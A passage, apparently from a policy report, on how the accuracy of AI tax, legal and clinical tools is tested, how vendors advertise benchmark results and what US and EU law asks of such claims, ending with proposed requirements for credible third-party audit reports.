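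In *Do Not 'Solely Rely' on AI Tax Advice, Says Taxpayer Advocate*, Shaw reports that Intuit said it had improved the chatbot's responses since the test and that its AI features went well beyond the chatbot, including accuracy checks and Spanish translation. H&R Block repeated that its monitoring showed no significant number of errors, but neither company gave an error rate.

The IRS has chatbots too, but Shaw notes that they choose from prewritten replies. These can't invent a rule, though they can still be unhelpful. In June 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, published *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat*, which covers chat tools for people who owe taxes. The IRS agreed with all nine of TIGTA's recommendations, including one to fix the automated chatbot's broken links and insufficient responses. The commercial assistants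 appear to have had no comparable outside inspection.

Human help can also fall short. During the 2025 filing season, TIGTA staff made 91 unannounced visits to IRS help centers and did not receive full assistance on 30 of them (Bramwell, 2026, *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers*). This figure cannot be compared directly with Fowler's error rate, because a visit could fall short without anyone giving a wrong answer. But a fair audit of a tax chatbot would put the same questions to human preparers, as Vals AI did with lawyers.

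### The 2025 and 2026 filing seasons

There seem to be no independent accuracy tests of Intuit Assist or AI Tax Assist for the 2025 or 2026 tax season. The 2024 results are too old to describe the current products.

Intuit tested general-purpose models before the 2026 tax season. Keela Robison, an Intuit vice president of product management, told Money (2026) that the models confused tax years and deadlines, didn't understand newly created tax benefits, and fell short on calculations even when they had been trained on the relevant tax code. This is weak evidence about how often the models fail, because Intuit competes with ChatGPT for people doing their taxes and Money's report includes no scores. It does help explain why human experts, not AI, write TurboTax's calculations, according to Intuit's website.

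Accountants use different tools built for research questions, such as Blue J, Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel Tax and CCH AnswerConnect. The published comparisons of these tools come mainly from the vendors. Blue J (2026) compares itself with its competitors using information each has published, and Thomson Reuters has its own comparison.

The closest thing to an outside test is an informal one that Celia Lau, a tax partner at the accounting firm Navolio & Tallman, wrote about for CalCPA, California's society of accountants. Her firm put the same questions to two popular AI research platforms, which she does not name, apparently in the summer of 2025. The platforms often gave confident but opposite answers, and neither was consistently right.

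Partnerships and similar businesses, whose owners are taxed on the profits, can choose to pay a California tax at the business level. In one test, Lau asked what happens if a business wants to do this for 2025 but has missed the payment due on 15 June. One platform answered that the business would owe penalties and interest, when in fact it could no longer make the choice for that year. The platform's citations either did not exist or did not support its answer. When Lau objected, it thanked her and gave more citations with the same faults.

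Both sales representatives told Lau that she wasn't asking the questions "correctly." H&R Block's defense in 2024 was roughly the same. If a head of tax can't word a question well enough, less experienced staff probably can't either. Lau doesn't say how many questions she asked or how many errors she found, and she thinks the platforms have probably improved since, so her account can't be used to estimate an error rate. But it shows that more than two years after legal vendors began promising that their tools wouldn't cite nonexistent sources, at least one professional tool was still doing so.

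### Tests of general-purpose chatbots

There is more evidence about general-purpose models, but none of it comes from testing a tax product. A filing program may give its chatbot better documents than ChatGPT has, and it doesn't let the chatbot do the arithmetic.

NerdWallet, a personal finance site that earns money from advertising partners, had three staff members each ask ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity the same seven questions. The team then graded the 63 transcripts. Woock reports in *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* that the chatbots got almost perfect scores on three questions from an IRS practice quiz for tax professionals. They did worse on four open-ended questions, for which each tester played a fictional taxpayer and revealed personal details only when asked.

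Some answers got the standard deduction wrong by nearly $3,000, offered a discontinued credit for a new Tesla, or denied an existing deduction for overtime pay. Several sent the taxpayer to the wrong state, and at least one chatbot seems to have inferred a home state from the tester's internet connection. The team used each chatbot's default version, so stronger models might have done better.

In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025), researchers at Loyola University Chicago gave a single model, GPT-4o from 2024, the statute on home sales and asked it to find a known inconsistency in the wording, a task for legal scholars. They ran three prompts once each, and the model succeeded only on the one that pointed to the ambiguous phrase. Those two failures in three attempts are the basis for a widely repeated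 but misleading figure in *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes* (Shibu, 2026), which reports that chatbots got a simple question, how much of the gain on a home sale is exempt from tax, wrong about two thirds of the time.

Benchmarks of return calculation are more informative. Column Tax, which makes tax filing software, built *TaxCalcBench* (2025) from tests of its own calculation engine. Each case gives a model complete information for an invented taxpayer, and a program compares the most important lines of the resulting return with the expected amounts. In October 2026, Han, Takashima and colleagues ran newer models on returns for tax year 2025 (*Law And Order*, 2026). The table gives the share of returns that were exactly right and the share of individual amounts that were right.

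| Model | Returns right | With web search | Amounts right | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 83.6% | 89.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 83.5% | 84.4% |

The models did much better when they wrote software than when they filled in returns. Han and colleagues had GPT-6 translate the tax forms and instructions into a program, check the program against sample returns and repair the faulty parts. The program got all 51 of the benchmark's returns right, though a test of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 6%. The founder of the tax company april told Money that its AI tool likewise helps write the tax software, and that the software, not the AI, then prepares the return.

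On harder professional questions, Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* found in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest of the models it tested on corporate tax research, at 77.64%. The best score on calculations was about 88%, but no model scored above 74% on preparing filings or on working out which rules and rulings apply.

### Why tax is easier to check, and why it is harder

Because most lines of a tax return have one correct amount, a program can grade thousands of returns without expert graders. *TaxCalcBench* takes its expected amounts from Column Tax's engine, which it treats as 100% accurate by definition, so an error in the engine would count against a model that got the amount right.

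Tax rules change every year, so an answer key goes out of date quickly. Until 2025, for example, most people could deduct no more than $10,000 of state and local taxes from their federal income. For 2025 the limit is $40,000, and it shrinks for people with incomes above $500,000. If a family in the 22% bracket paid $20,000 in these taxes and itemizes its deductions either way, a tool that applied the old limit would overstate its tax by $2,200. These yearly changes are probably why web search helped GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 so much.

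Looking up a tax rule can also produce a wrong answer, because a search can return an outdated rule from a government website. Caroline Bruckner, a tax professor at American University, told CBS News that the IRS website has to carry information that was true in 2020 as well as information that is true in 2025. An auditor should therefore include questions whose answers have just changed and ask some of them for two different tax years.

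The other difficulty is that customers leave out personal facts because they don't know which ones matter, whereas *TaxCalcBench* gives the model everything it needs. An auditor can use a hidden profile that the tester reveals piece by piece, as NerdWallet did, and mark the tool down if it never asks for the missing facts. *TaxBench*, which Columbia University's DAPLab was still developing in July 2026, is meant to score whether AI agents request missing information and whether the finished return is right.

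### What the accuracy guarantees cover

Intuit and H&R Block both answer criticism of their chatbots by pointing to their guarantees. Intuit promises "100% accurate calculations, audit support and a maximum refund," and H&R Block describes its guarantee in nearly the same words. Eaton (2024), in *Why Businesses Shouldn't Rely on AI-Powered Tax Prep Advice*, reports that both companies also told Fowler they would help customers whom the IRS audited because of the AI's bad advice.

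These commitments mostly concern the filed return. A promise of accurate calculations covers what the software does with the numbers a customer enters, and human experts write that part of TurboTax. The promise doesn't obviously cover a customer who enters the wrong numbers because of something the chatbot said. If someone leaves out a $2,000 cryptocurrency loss because the chatbot wrongly said the wash-sale rule applied, the software can calculate the tax perfectly and the customer still pays too much.

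Help with an audit is useful only if the IRS finds a problem, and the IRS has little reason to question a return on which someone overpaid. The guarantee is even less likely to help when bad advice causes no error on the return. For example, a customer might sell a house this year instead of next because of what a chatbot said, and the return would report the sale correctly even though the timing was a mistake.

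A guarantee also isn't evidence of a low error rate. A company can afford one if mistakes are rare, but also if customers seldom notice them or they are cheap to fix. Intuit and H&R Block could help answer the question by publishing how many claims they pay and how many of those began with an answer from the assistant.

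## How vendors use audit results, and how the law treats their claims

An outside test is more persuasive than a vendor's own slogan, so vendors soon advertise good results. In July 2026 three companies each presented themselves as the winner of the same study, NOHARM, which measures how often an AI system's advice could harm a patient. Doximity announced its result on 15 July, OpenEvidence on 20 July and AMBOSS on 28 July.

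### Three winners of one study

| Company | What it announced | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Doximity | First among all AI systems on the "real-world clinical sample" | F1 scores, apparently from 100 cases that the researchers typed in by hand |
| OpenEvidence | Doctors chose it over every other AI chatbot combined | The tools that doctors used for 202 answers in the trial |
| AMBOSS | Highest F1 score (86.15%) and severe errors in the fewest cases (2.9%) | The automated test of all 1,100 tasks |

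The claims in AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) match the paper most closely. Wu and colleagues' primary measure was F1, which penalizes both harmful and missing advice, and AMBOSS's severe-error rate of 2.9% is the lowest they report. But AMBOSS left out their finding that severe errors showed no statistically significant difference among the four specialized tools. The 1,100 tasks give about as much statistical information as 150 unrelated cases, so the 95% interval around AMBOSS's rate is about 1% to 7%, which includes the worst tool's rate of 5.4%.

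AMBOSS also used the trial of 101 physicians to argue that patient safety depends partly on whether doctors use AI at all. It did not mention that the AI in the trial was GPT-5.4. The randomized comparison supports the claim that AI assistance improved doctors' plans. AMBOSS went further and wrote that clinicians who use good AI effectively outperform those who don't use it. That claim resembles a second comparison in the trial, based on who actually used the AI. Wu and colleagues call this comparison exploratory and non-causal because skill and case difficulty may affect who uses it.

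Doximity ranked first in a smaller, manual test that covered only about a tenth of the benchmark and that the researchers call exploratory. Its press release describes this "real-world clinical sample" as the part of the benchmark closest to how physicians use these tools. That is a fair argument for typing cases into a website, as doctors do. The notes to Doximity's announcement also limit its chart to "top U.S. models," and in August the company's chief executive told investors that Doximity Ask was the top "U.S.-based" model. This wording excludes AMBOSS, the Berlin-based company that led the full test.

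One company asked for a repeat of the manual test. In an email quoted in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (Lazarus, 2026), OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, objected to letting "AIs with perfect memories" ask for re-tests and implied that the company was Doximity. The objection has some force, because the researchers asked for API access under which the vendor would store none of the questions, but that protection did not cover cases typed into a public website. The researchers published both results.

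OpenEvidence's own claim is about how often doctors used its tool and has little to do with accuracy. In one part of the trial, doctors could use any resource they liked. OpenEvidence (2026) announced that they used its tool for 22.3% of their answers, against 19.8% for all other "external" chatbots combined. Out of 202 answers, that is about 45 against 40, a difference far too small to show a preference.

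The headline also omits the word "external." In the study, that word covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar products, but apparently not the GPT-5.4 chat window that the researchers provided. Doctors sent that window at least one message in 222 cases, but the researchers assigned it in only 202. If doctors obeyed the ban on AI in the third part of the trial, at least 20 of the 222 cases came from the free-choice part. Counting them with the other chatbots could well put those chatbots ahead.

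In the same announcement, OpenEvidence told readers to take the NOHARM benchmark "with a grain of salt" because it had not been peer reviewed. The count of doctors' choices comes from the same paper.

On 19 October, Doximity's chief medical officer published a nearly identical version of the July post without OpenEvidence's name, *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026). The next day, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reported that the two companies had settled their lawsuits against each other. Neither company appears to have linked the two events. The new version is easier to defend because the Stanford-Harvard paper does show that the specialized tools as a group beat the general-purpose models.

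When a benchmark has several measures, more than one company can usually advertise a first place. If four tools were equally good and three measures were independent, the same tool would lead on all three only one time in 16. Real measures overlap, so the chance of one tool leading on all of them is higher than that.

Rankings also go out of date. AMBOSS's *Ranked #1 in Stanford–Harvard NOHARM Study for clinical care safety* (2026) announced first place in February among 31 systems, on an earlier version of the benchmark. ARISE, the research network behind NOHARM, now runs a public leaderboard. According to its *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, developers submit an API endpoint that must stay available for at least 72 hours, and the team reviews results by hand before publishing them. Buyers therefore need the date and benchmark version behind a rank, and some assurance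 that the endpoint ran the same software customers get.

### A 13% advantage over lawyers

The legal research company Alexi did something similar with its score in the October 2025 Vals AI study. Alexi scored 80% on accuracy and the lawyers scored 71%, which Alexi called "a 9-point or 13% relative advantage." Both figures are correct, since 9 is about 13% of 71. Alexi could also have said that it lost 31% fewer points than the lawyers (20 instead of 29). All three figures describe the same result, but a reader who sees only the largest may overestimate the gap.

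Alexi's choice of comparison matters more. ChatGPT also scored 80% on accuracy, so Alexi compared its own accuracy only with the lawyers'. It compared itself with ChatGPT on citing primary law and on how often it answered, where it did better. ChatGPT left four times as many questions unanswered, but Alexi answered 99% of the 200 questions, so the difference was about eight unanswered questions against two.

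Alexi also says that Vals "independently validated" its product, but Vals let vendors withdraw before publication.

### What US law asks of a reliability claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, can act against deceptive advertising under Section 5 of the FTC Act. As the advocacy group Free Press (2026) summarized the test, a claim is deceptive only if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and is material, meaning that it matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to show that the claim fooled any particular person.

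A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before it advertises. Good test results obtained later don't excuse the original advertisement. If the company says studies prove its claim, it needs at least the level of proof it describes. By this standard, a vendor that promised "hallucination-free" citations needed evidence when it first made that promise.

The law generally requires a company to have evidence for its claims, not to publish it. The Stanford audit found no clear public evidence for the legal vendors' early claims, but this alone doesn't show that the vendors broke any rule. It is also unclear how good the evidence must be. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the standard for AI performance claims to require information about both testing and training, but says the standard is still developing.

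Competitors can sue under the Lanham Act, a federal law against false or misleading commercial advertising. Customers can't, because the plaintiff needs a commercial interest that the advertising has damaged. A competitor can defeat a "tests show" claim by proving that the tests don't support it, even without proving that the product is worse. AMBOSS's ranking would probably survive such a suit if its figures are right. A rival would have to argue that a claim to rank first, though true, misleads doctors when the differences are not significant.

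A company can find it hard to stop a rival's advertising by criticizing the study behind it. Johnson & Johnson advertised a study of past patients that put the risk of death about 50% lower with its prostate cancer drug than with Bayer's, and Bayer alleged severe flaws in the study. The advertising law scholar Tushnet (2026), in *Bayer can't enjoin J&J's cancer superiority claims by showing methodological disputes*, reports that a New York federal court refused in April to stop the advertising while the case continued. Bayer could still win the case.

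The Lanham Act can also apply to a tester that has something to sell. The advertising technology company DoubleVerify sued Adalytics over a report criticizing DoubleVerify's products. The judge thought the report read more like analysis than advertising, but *Despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims* (Tushnet, 2026) reports that most of the case went ahead. DoubleVerify had pointed to Adalytics's own statement that it publishes such research to attract business. A university team that sells nothing is much safer, although a vendor could still sue it for defamation.

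Doximity and OpenEvidence took a dispute over advertising to court. HealthExec's *Doximity and OpenEvidence sue each other* reports that Doximity accused OpenEvidence of promoting itself with false claims. The companies settled, so that accusation will not go to trial.

State laws against deceptive trade practices provide a third way to challenge vendors' claims. Attorneys general enforce these laws, and customers can often sue too. But the Texas law, for example, excludes lawsuits by business customers with assets of $25 million or more, so a large hospital or law firm would depend on the attorney general.

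All three routes work best against precise claims. A court can decide whether "98% accurate" is true, but it may treat "the kind you can stake your reputation on" as ordinary sales talk. This gives vendors a reason to replace specific claims with vague praise, which is roughly what happened when legal marketing moved from "hallucination-free" to "fiduciary-grade." There is no sign that legal risk caused that change, and the Stanford audit may explain it just as well.

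### Three cases

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals gave it patient data. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.001%, or fewer than one in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that such figures were likely inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals.

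Pieces denied wrongdoing and signed a five-year agreement that imposed no fine. When the company advertises a performance figure, it must either explain what the figure means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor and keep its marketing consistent with the findings. The agreement doesn't establish a true error rate.

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer." In its 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The FTC therefore didn't need to measure how often the chatbot was wrong. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order, which became final in early 2025, prohibits the company from advertising that its service performs like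 a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

Workado sold a detector that it said could recognize AI-written text with over 98% accuracy. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) alleges that the underlying model was trained to classify academic writing, that customers mostly submitted marketing text, and that the model was about 53% accurate in testing on non-academic text written by AI.

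The order lasts 20 years and prohibits Workado from making claims about its detectors without competent and reliable evidence. Workado must keep that evidence and write to its customers about the settlement, but the order requires no payment. The proposed order also required Workado to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim, but the FTC's summary of the final order does not mention this duty. The FTC approved the final order 3–0, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates the approval to 28 August 2025. According to CyberScoop, Workado did not formally admit wrongdoing.

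Workado's case is the most useful one for vendors of professional tools, because the detector's fault was a mismatch between its training data and what customers used it for. The same reasoning would presumably apply if a vendor advertised a legal tool's 95% score on bar exam questions to lawyers with live disputes.

### The FTC's position in 2026

The FTC's newest policy on AI accuracy, proposed on 1 July by a 2–0 vote, concerns a different problem. The FTC (2026) says that companies may deceive customers if they secretly steer their AI systems away from accurate answers for ideological reasons. It also argues that federal law overrides state laws that require such steering, and it names Colorado's AI law. The public could comment until 31 July. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous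 AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), hallucinations would not by themselves raise concerns under Section 5 in the FTC's proposal, because they come from technical limits and not from design decisions. A legal tool that misstates a case would therefore not be deceptive merely because it is wrong. But Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that the proposal treats AI companies' marketing as a promise to give the best answer they can. A vendor that advertises a tool as free of hallucinations makes a much more specific promise, which this reasoning does not protect.

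The FTC is also still bringing ordinary cases about false AI claims. In August 2026 it finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over an "Active Listening" marketing service that they said used AI (FTC, 2026). The service was sold to businesses, which suggests that the agency will protect them as well as households. The FTC has not publicly brought a case about the error rate of a research tool for lawyers or doctors.

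### The user's duty to check

Even when a vendor's claim is false, the professional is usually responsible for the result. In July 2024, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 applied its model rules, which most states follow, to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers' duty of competence includes a reasonable understanding of what their tools can and can't do, and they must supervise the lawyers and staff who use them. In *United States v. Farris*, the Sixth Circuit faulted the lawyer for failing to check a brief that his staff had prepared with CoCounsel.

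The amount of checking the opinion requires depends on the tool and the task. A tool designed for legal work may need less, particularly if the lawyer's experience with it gives a reasonable basis for trusting it. This is sensible, but lawyers can't easily judge whether their experience justifies that trust. If a lawyer checks 20 answers and finds no mistakes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the tool's error rate is still 14%. Few lawyers will check the 300 answers needed to bring that limit down to 1%.

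If published error rates showed that a tool was much worse at questions about overruled cases, a firm could check those answers more carefully. Without such figures, the safe choice is to read every source for every answer, which uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. The Stanford researchers made a similar argument in 2024.

The law is less settled for doctors. A patient who sues for malpractice usually has to show that the doctor fell below the accepted standard of care, and a bad recommendation from software does not automatically excuse the doctor. Lazarus reports that courts are still working out how to divide liability between the doctor, the hospital and the AI vendor. More than a dozen new state laws in 2026 govern AI in healthcare, and most of them require a person to approve AI-assisted decisions before they reach a patient.

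In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) loosened its oversight of software that supports clinical decisions, as long as doctors can independently check the software's reasoning. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) says this moves more responsibility for safety to developers and health systems.

The FDA's condition works better for bad advice than for missing advice. A doctor can look up the study behind a recommended drug, but has nothing to look up when the tool leaves out a test. Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, and Wu and colleagues write that a trusted answer that is incomplete "looks identical to one that is comprehensive." Doctors can guard against omissions only by making their own list first, or by knowing from published results what the tool tends to leave out.

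### Europe and the United Kingdom

European Union (EU) and United Kingdom rules differ most from US rules on comparisons with named competitors. Advertisers in both may compare only features that are relevant and verifiable, and the EU's highest court has held that buyers must be able to find out how to check the comparison. Under that rule, a vendor claiming that its tool "outranks OpenEvidence" would have to let buyers find out what was measured and how it was tested. UK advertising rules also require companies to hold documentary evidence before they publish an objective claim, much as the FTC does.

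EU law is stricter about clinical software. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally counts as a medical device of at least medium risk, so an outside body has to assess it before sale. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires makers of high-risk systems to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use, though this duty was not due to apply to medical devices until August 2027. Research tools for private law firms are not on the Act's high-risk list, so it does not require their makers to tell lawyers how accurate they are.

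## What a credible third-party report would contain

Each of the five main audits of legal and clinical tools left out something buyers would want to know before relying on the result. The omissions differ, and together they suggest what auditors should publish whenever they test a vendor's reliability claim.

### The requirements

1. The claim, quoted word for word, with its date and the definition of an error that it implies. LexisNexis promised links to real documents and the Stanford team counted false or unsupported answers, so both could be right about the same product.
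2. The product, its version, its settings and the test dates. OpenEvidence has no public version number, so Feng and colleagues could identify it only as the software available on 15 June 2026. They also set the general-purpose models to vary their answers as little as possible, which a doctor using an ordinary chat window can't do.
3. Who paid, who supplied the questions and the accounts, and who could stop publication. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer that the company would grant access to its API "case by case," and only if it could be "very vocal" about how researchers ran the test. Readers should know about such conditions, even harmless ones.
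4. Where the questions came from and which ones the auditors dropped. Vals AI disclosed that it had dropped a question naming the wrong jurisdiction, and that three of the four products had noticed the mistake. The New York University team published only examples of its hospital questions.
5. Who graded the answers, what they could see, how often they agreed, and why they gave any odd marks. ChatGPT did not try to answer one Vals AI question about campaign contribution limits but received an average of half a point. Vals AI's own commentary puts this down to "unknown reasons."
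6. The severity of each error. In the Stanford audit, a citation that was off by one year counted the same as a Supreme Court decision turned upside down.
7. Refusals and omissions, each counted separately. Magesh and colleagues graded a partial answer as correct if nothing in it was false, and grouped refusals with correct answers that had no source.
8. A margin of error for every rate. Vals AI's written report has none, although its four products finished within 4 points of one another. If a product's scores on single questions had a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin on its average over 200 questions would be about 4 points either way.
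9. How professionals do on the same questions. The Stanford audit had no such comparison.
10. How a general-purpose model with web search does, since many buyers would otherwise use one. GPT-4 had no search in the Stanford audit, which probably flattered the legal tools.
11. The answers themselves. Because Feng and colleagues released all their data, another team could use the same questions within months to show that AI judges favor their own answers.
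12. Some questions that stay private. Feng and colleagues kept none back.
13. A date after which the result lapses. None of the five audits has one, so readers have to judge for themselves whether figures from 2024 still apply.

### How the five audits score

| Requirement | Stanford legal audit | Vals AI legal research | New York University | Real-POCQi | NOHARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's claim quoted and tested | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
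| Version, settings and dates | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Free of vendor control | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Source of questions documented | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Graders and their agreement | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Severity of errors | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Refusals and omissions | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Statistical uncertainty | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
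| Comparison with professionals | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| General-purpose model with search | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Answers released | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Private questions for a retest | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expiry date | No | No | No | No | No |

Some of these marks are debatable. The New York University team tested the general marketing claim that retrieval from medical literature improves answers, not a particular vendor's promise. Their study gets a "partly" for search because one of its comparators, Google's AI Overview, searches the web. Wu and colleagues get the same mark for NOHARM because their methods section doesn't mention web search for the general-purpose models. If those models couldn't search, part of the specialized tools' lead may come from their access to documents.

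The requirements are not equally important, so adding up the marks would be a mistake. Readers can often calculate a missing margin of error from published counts, but they can't work out what a withdrawn product scored or whether unpublished questions favored one system. Vendor control is therefore a more serious problem for the Vals AI study than its missing margins of error.

Releasing answers also conflicts with keeping questions private. The Stanford team released a random half of its material, and Wu and colleagues released 30% of their cases. Both are reasonable compromises, but random selection matters more than the exact share. If auditors chose which questions to publish, critics could suspect them of hiding those that made a product look better or worse.

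### An example

A one-page report on Lexis+ AI, filled in from the Stanford audit, might look like this. The 95% confidence intervals use the Wilson method.

| Item | Lexis+ AI |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Hallucination-free linked legal citations" (LexisNexis, 25 October 2023) |
| Finding | True in the narrow sense that links lead to real documents. False in the sense that answers are true and their sources support them. |
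| Product | Chat window on the web, one answer per question, a new conversation each time. No version number. Answers changed during the test. |
| Test dates | 22 March to 22 April 2024 |
| Independence | Researchers at Stanford and Yale, whom LexisNexis did not pay. The company took no part and could not block publication. |
| Questions | 202, chosen to be hard and registered in advance. Not a sample of everyday use. |
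| Graders | Three people with legal expertise. A fourth regraded 48 answers from the four systems and agreed on 85.4% (kappa 0.77). |
| Accurate | 131 answers, or 65% (58% to 71%) |
| Incomplete | 37 answers, or 18% (14% to 24%), with refusals and uncited answers counted together |
| Hallucinated | 34 answers, or 17% (12% to 23%) |
| Likely causes | Poor search in 47% of hallucinations, inapplicable authority in 38%, faulty reasoning in 28%. Some had several causes. |
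| Severity and omissions | Not graded |
| Comparisons | GPT-4 without search hallucinated on 43%. No lawyers and no model with search. |
| Published answers | A random half. The rest are private. |
| Lapsed | Late April 2024, when LexisNexis released a new version |

A buyer could read this in two minutes and learn both the finding and its limits. The finding has two parts because the result depends on what "hallucination-free" means, and reporting only one would mislead some readers. The note about everyday use is there so that a law firm doesn't treat 17% as the error rate its own lawyers should expect.

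The Stanford team published its result about a month after it went out of date. The result was still worth publishing, because LexisNexis had been making the claim since October 2023, while selling the version that failed. But a firm choosing a research tool in June 2024 would have needed a new test.

### Who could do the testing

University researchers have the most freedom to publish unfavorable results. They led four of the five audits, though Feng and colleagues needed OpenEvidence's help. NOHARM's funders, including the National Institutes of Health and the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, had no role in designing the study or deciding what to publish.

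Academics seldom repeat a test. Running the same questions on a new version of a product is useful to buyers, but journals and funders prefer new work. Researchers may also be drawn to surprising results, and some consult for AI companies. Joel Selanikio, a pediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital, told Spichak that medicine lacks a framework for continually comparing specialized tools with general-purpose models and with one another.

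The ARISE network comes closest to providing a credible third-party report. Four of its members, Peter Brodeur, Ethan Goh, Adam Rodman and Jonathan Chen, led *The State of Clinical AI*, a report that Stanford Medicine announced in January 2026. To join the network's public leaderboard, developers must accept a submission agreement, and ARISE then tests their software automatically.

This makes repeated testing much cheaper, but the developer still decides whether and when to take part. Doximity's chief executive, Jeff Tangney, told Palmer that his company would be "selective" about granting access. A company that expects a poor score can stay out. UpToDate's owner stayed out of NOHARM, though not necessarily for that reason. Leaderboard operators also need companies to keep submitting products, so they have a reason to avoid offending them.

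Vals AI depends on vendors even more, since some of the companies it tests are also its customers. Still, it has recruited law firms, practicing lawyers and law librarians on a scale that no university has matched in law. Some of its graders came from Vanderbilt's AI Law Lab and Brigham Young University's law school. Vals AI could remove much of the bias by letting vendors withdraw only before they receive the first question. It would probably lose some participants, but readers could trust the remaining scores much more.

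Law librarians know what lawyers ask and already compare research tools, and some of them graded answers for Vals AI. But their published comparisons have been small, and their libraries depend on subscriptions from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which often sponsor librarians' conferences. A professional body that tested these products would have to use its members' money.

Buyers have the most power, because vendors want their business. OpenEvidence now signs contracts with hospitals, according to Palmer, and a hospital could insist on four things before signing:

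- an account that allows automated testing
- a version that stays fixed while the test runs
- notice of major updates
- the right to publish the results

Small practices and two-lawyer firms can't negotiate such terms. Also, a buyer who has spent a large sum on a tool may not want to say publicly that it performs badly.

Only regulators could make vendors take part. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has run a comparable program for face recognition, and the Treasury's inspector general examined the IRS's own chat tools in 2026. But the Food and Drug Administration loosened its oversight of clinical decision software in January, so new compulsory tests in the United States look unlikely for now. Government priorities also change with elections, so a program that depends on them could disappear within a few years.

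The most promising arrangement is probably for a research network to do the testing and a group of large buyers to make participation a condition of purchase. The buyers would solve the access problem, and the network would decide what to publish. The buyers should pay the network in advance, so that its fee doesn't depend on the result.

### Existing reporting standards

Auditors of medical tools can start from existing checklists. TRIPOD-LLM, which *Nature Medicine* published in January 2025, has 19 main items and 50 subitems for healthcare studies that use large language models. It covers the model version, the prompts, how graders marked the answers, funding and data sharing. CHART, also from 2025, is a closer fit because it covers studies of chatbots that give health advice.

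Both checklists are voluntary and meant for research papers. They don't ask researchers to quote a vendor's advertising or to set an expiry date. A study can follow a checklist perfectly and still use unrepresentative questions, because researchers only have to describe what they did.

The Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, has a template called an applied model card for summarizing a product's purpose, known risks and test results. The developer fills in the card, so it is not an audit, but it would be a good place for an auditor to find a precise claim to test.

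The US government went further with its HTI-1 rule. Since January 2025, companies that sell certified electronic health record systems have had to show users 31 facts about the predictive tools they supply, including how the developer tested them. The rule does not cover a chatbot that a doctor opens in a browser, which is how many doctors use these products. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing the requirement, so hospitals may lose this source of information.

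Law and tax appear to have no equivalent. The American Bar Association's opinion on generative AI calls on lawyers to understand the tools they use, but it can't require vendors to publish information that would help them do so.

### Cost

Expert grading is expensive. For Vals AI, two graders scored each of five sets of answers to 200 questions, which makes 2,000 gradings. At ten minutes each, that is about 333 hours. The lawyers averaged 23 minutes per question, which adds about 77 hours. At $200 an hour, the total would be about $82,000, not including the cost of writing the questions. The ten minutes and the hourly rate are both guesses, but the total is probably within a factor of ten. Split among 20 large law firms, it would be about $4,100 each.

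Feng and colleagues say the cost of collecting new expert ratings makes it hard to keep a test current. Their method makes the problem worse because doctors have to compare the answers again whenever a product changes.

Most of the work in Wu and colleagues' study came at the start. Physicians gave 12,747 ratings to possible actions, which would take about 212 hours at a minute per rating. Software could then match each new product's answers to the rated actions. Its matches agreed with physicians' matches about as well as physicians' matches agreed with one another (average kappas of 0.80 and 0.78), but it was strict about implied actions, so people still need to check a sample.

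It's unclear whether this would work in law. A list of the points a good answer must contain could be reused in the same way, but someone would have to update it whenever the law changed. Checking whether a cited case supports a sentence is also harder to automate than checking whether an answer recommends a blood test. For now, software could confirm that the sources exist, and lawyers could read them to check that they support the answer.

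### Leaked questions

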